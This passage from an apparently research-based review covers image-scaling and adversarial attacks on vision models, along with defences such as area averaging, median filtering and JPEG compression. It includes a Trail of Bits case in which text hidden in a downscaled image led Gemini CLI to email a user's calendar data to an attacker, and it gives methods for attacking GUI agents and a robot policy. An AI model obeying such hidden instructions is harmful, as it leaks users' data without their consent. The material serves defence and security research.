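| Centre crop of any size | 52 |
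| JPEG quality from 50 to 100 | 70 |

The attacker has to work out the pre-processing pipeline only once per service, and even the largest number of queries this takes is small compared with the thousands that each adversarial image may need. Keeping the pipeline secret therefore protects the service very little.

The method requires the attacker's guesses to include the true pre-processing operation, and it relies on the service always giving the same answer to the same image. Random pre-processing would interfere with it, and Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier findings that even a little random noise impedes existing decision-based attacks.

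### How resizing can swap one picture for another

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, made images that show one thing at full size and another after a program shrinks them. One looked like a sheep to a person, but Baidu's image classification service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The attack requires no knowledge of the network, which correctly classifies the shrunken picture it receives. Nearly all the default resizing methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three popular machine learning frameworks, were vulnerable. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun and Tencent, although their pipeline details were hidden.

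The cause is that many resizing methods skip most of the image, as Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. A resizing program computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels in a window σ pixels wide. It then moves the window by β pixels, where β is the old width divided by the new width. If β is the same in both directions, the share of the original pixels that the program reads is at most

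r = (σ / β)²

The ImageNet pipeline described earlier shrinks a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph to 341×256, so β is about 11.7. Nearest-neighbour resizing has a window one pixel wide and uses 0.7% of the photograph's pixels. Bilinear resizing, with a two-pixel window, uses about 3%, and bicubic resizing, with a four-pixel window, uses at most 12%. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls what the network receives, while a person sees a mostly unchanged photograph. Larger uploads make the attack easier because r is inversely proportional to the square of β.

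Area averaging prevents this by making the window as wide as the step (σ = β) and giving every pixel equal weight. Suppose a block of 16 black pixels shrinks to one. With nearest-neighbour resizing, turning the sampled pixel white makes the new pixel white. With area averaging, the same change moves the new pixel only a sixteenth of the way from black to white, and the attacker would have to turn half the block white to reach mid-grey. Pillow, a Python image library, offers similar protection by widening its bilinear and bicubic windows in proportion to β. OpenCV and TensorFlow kept those windows fixed in the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined.

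In a test of the attack on a VGG19 network, 36 people described what they saw in the altered images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most people did not notice the hidden picture once β exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always noticed it.

The attacks they designed specifically for area averaging produced the attacker's label every time, but only by largely overwriting the original picture. One version had to change about half the pixels in most images. Such an attack is pointless, because an attacker who doesn't need to fool a human viewer could submit an unaltered picture of the target class.

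Area averaging can leave faint traces of the hidden picture, which sometimes cause a wrong label, though not the one the attacker wanted. A median filter applied only to the pixels that the resizing program will read avoids this. It replaces each of these pixels with the median of its neighbourhood, leaving out any others that the program will read. This restored the original prediction on at least 99.6% of the attacked images and changed the prediction on about 1% of clean ones. An attacker who knew about the filter had to change around 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood to defeat it, and changing 20% already left visible marks.

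Another option is to detect the attacks. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that they could reliably detect attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

### Combining scaling with an ordinary attack

Secure resizing stops an attacker from hiding a completely different picture, but an ordinary adversarial example needs only a small change to the picture that the network receives. Area averaging preserves this change if the attacker copies it onto every pixel in a block.

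*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) combines the two methods in a query attack that jointly targets the resizing step, any defence attached to it, and the network. Most existing scaling defences were ineffective against this attack, and the paper also demonstrates the problem on a commercial image analysis service.

Sitawarin and colleagues included this attack in their comparison. With nearest-neighbour resizing, it needed an average perturbation of 3.9 to cause any wrong label, compared with 3.7 for their own method and 16.5 for an attack that did not account for the resizing. To cause a particular label, however, it needed 112.6, compared with 23.5 for their method. Resizing can therefore reduce the perturbation needed for an ordinary attack, even when the attacker has no second picture to hide.

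### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

Scaling attacks have become more dangerous because some systems that read images can now also take actions. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images in which written instructions appear only after shrinking. The company used one against Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When the user uploaded an apparently harmless picture, the assistant followed the hidden text and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. It could do this without asking because its connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, approved every action automatically by default.

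Similar attacks worked on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture instead of the one the model received, so the user could not spot the text. The researchers first had to identify each system's resizing method, so they submitted test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025) lists dithering and audio conversion among other processing steps that attackers might exploit in the same way.

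Trail of Bits advises operators to limit the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and to show users exactly what the model receives. It also warns against relying on the least vulnerable resizing method. This warning seems to conflict with Quiring and colleagues' recommendation of area averaging.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks because the attacks differ. The 2020 experiments tested whether an attacker could hide a whole photograph well enough to change a classifier's answer. An attacker hiding text can choose a picture with large dark areas and needs only enough contrast for a model to read the words. Area averaging should still make this much harder, but Trail of Bits gives no measurements for it, and the older results may not carry over to models that read text well. The company considers explicit user confirmation before text in an image can trigger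 a sensitive action to be the strongest defence, and this works however the text got there.

### Tests on newer kinds of system

Three papers from 2026 tested simple pre-processing on systems that do more than classify photographs. The first, *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026), concerns agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Ran and Zhao attacked two vision-language models, OS-Atlas and UGround, which take a screenshot and an instruction and output the coordinates to click. In one example, the attack moved a click from a quantity field to the checkout button. They used 100 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255, without accounting for pre-processing, and then applied either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight Gaussian blur.

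| Model and measure | No pre-processing | JPEG | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, clean accuracy | 84.2% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| OS-Atlas, click misses its target | 75.1% | 19.6% | 20.9% |
| OS-Atlas, click lands where the attacker wants | 44.9% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| UGround, clean accuracy | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| UGround, click misses its target | 72.9% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| UGround, click lands where the attacker wants | 62.7% | 3.8% | 2.3% |

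Both operations help a great deal against this attack. Pre-processing may itself cause some of the remaining misses, since JPEG also makes OS-Atlas miss more often on clean screenshots. But Ran and Zhao state that these results do not establish robustness against an attacker who optimises through the operation.

Tae and Lee (2026) tested such an attacker against π0, a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Their attack, *DRIFT* (unrelated to Guesmi and Shafique's defence of the same name), pasted a patterned patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's view, covering about 2% of the image. In simulation, the patch made the robot fail nearly every task it could otherwise complete.

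The attack often still worked after JPEG compression at quality 75 or above. At quality 50 or below, it largely failed on three of the four sets of tasks, but on the fourth, which has longer tasks, it succeeded 16% to 21% of the time even at quality 10. When Tae and Lee included the compression in the attack's optimisation, success at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%.

JPEG therefore remained much more effective here than it did for image classifiers, where a white-box attack reduced accuracy to almost zero. This may be because one fixed patch has to work across many scenes and tasks, or because the adaptive attack was weak. Räber and colleagues' attack on JPEG became much stronger with more steps, and Tae and Lee report only one adaptive result. An operator should treat 28.7% as a minimum for what an informed attacker can achieve.

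Detectors of AI-generated images are a harder case for pre-processing. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) studies detectors that compress and rebuild a picture with an image generator's autoencoder. Reconstruction error tends to be lower for generated pictures than for real photographs, so the detectors flag pictures with low error. The attack perturbs a generated picture to raise this error. At perturbation budgets of 3/255 to 4/255, the detectors generally did no better than guessing at ranking generated pictures above real ones.

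The researchers then applied JPEG compression or blur to the pictures, as might happen when somebody posts them online. Light processing, such as JPEG at quality 90, slightly improved detection of the attacked pictures. Stronger processing more than cancelled this gain, and the detectors still generally mistook attacked pictures for real ones, even though the attack did not account for the processing. A plausible explanation is that these detectors depend heavily on fine detail, so compression removes the evidence they need along with the perturbation.

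### When should an operator add pre-processing?

Adding JPEG compression or blur makes most sense when the likely attacker prepared the images for another system or cannot send many queries. The operator should first measure how much accuracy the deployed model loses on ordinary inputs, because the same JPEG setting lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy by about five points and UGround's by less than one. If a persistent attacker can query the service, limiting queries is likely to be more useful than keeping the pipeline secret.

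Resizing is a weakness mainly when a person approves one version of an image and a model acts on another. This can happen when a moderator reviews uploads at full size, when someone checks pictures before adding them to a training set, or when a user gives an assistant a file from a stranger. Area averaging and a limit on upload size are easy precautions in all these cases, and showing people the resized image lets them catch attacks that the precautions miss.

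The operator should test a proposed pre-processing step, like any defence, with an attack that takes it into account. With HopSkipJump, JPEG compression made the network more than twice as easy to fool for an attacker who knew about it, but an operator who tested only the unaware attack would have concluded that compression made the network more than twice as hard to fool.
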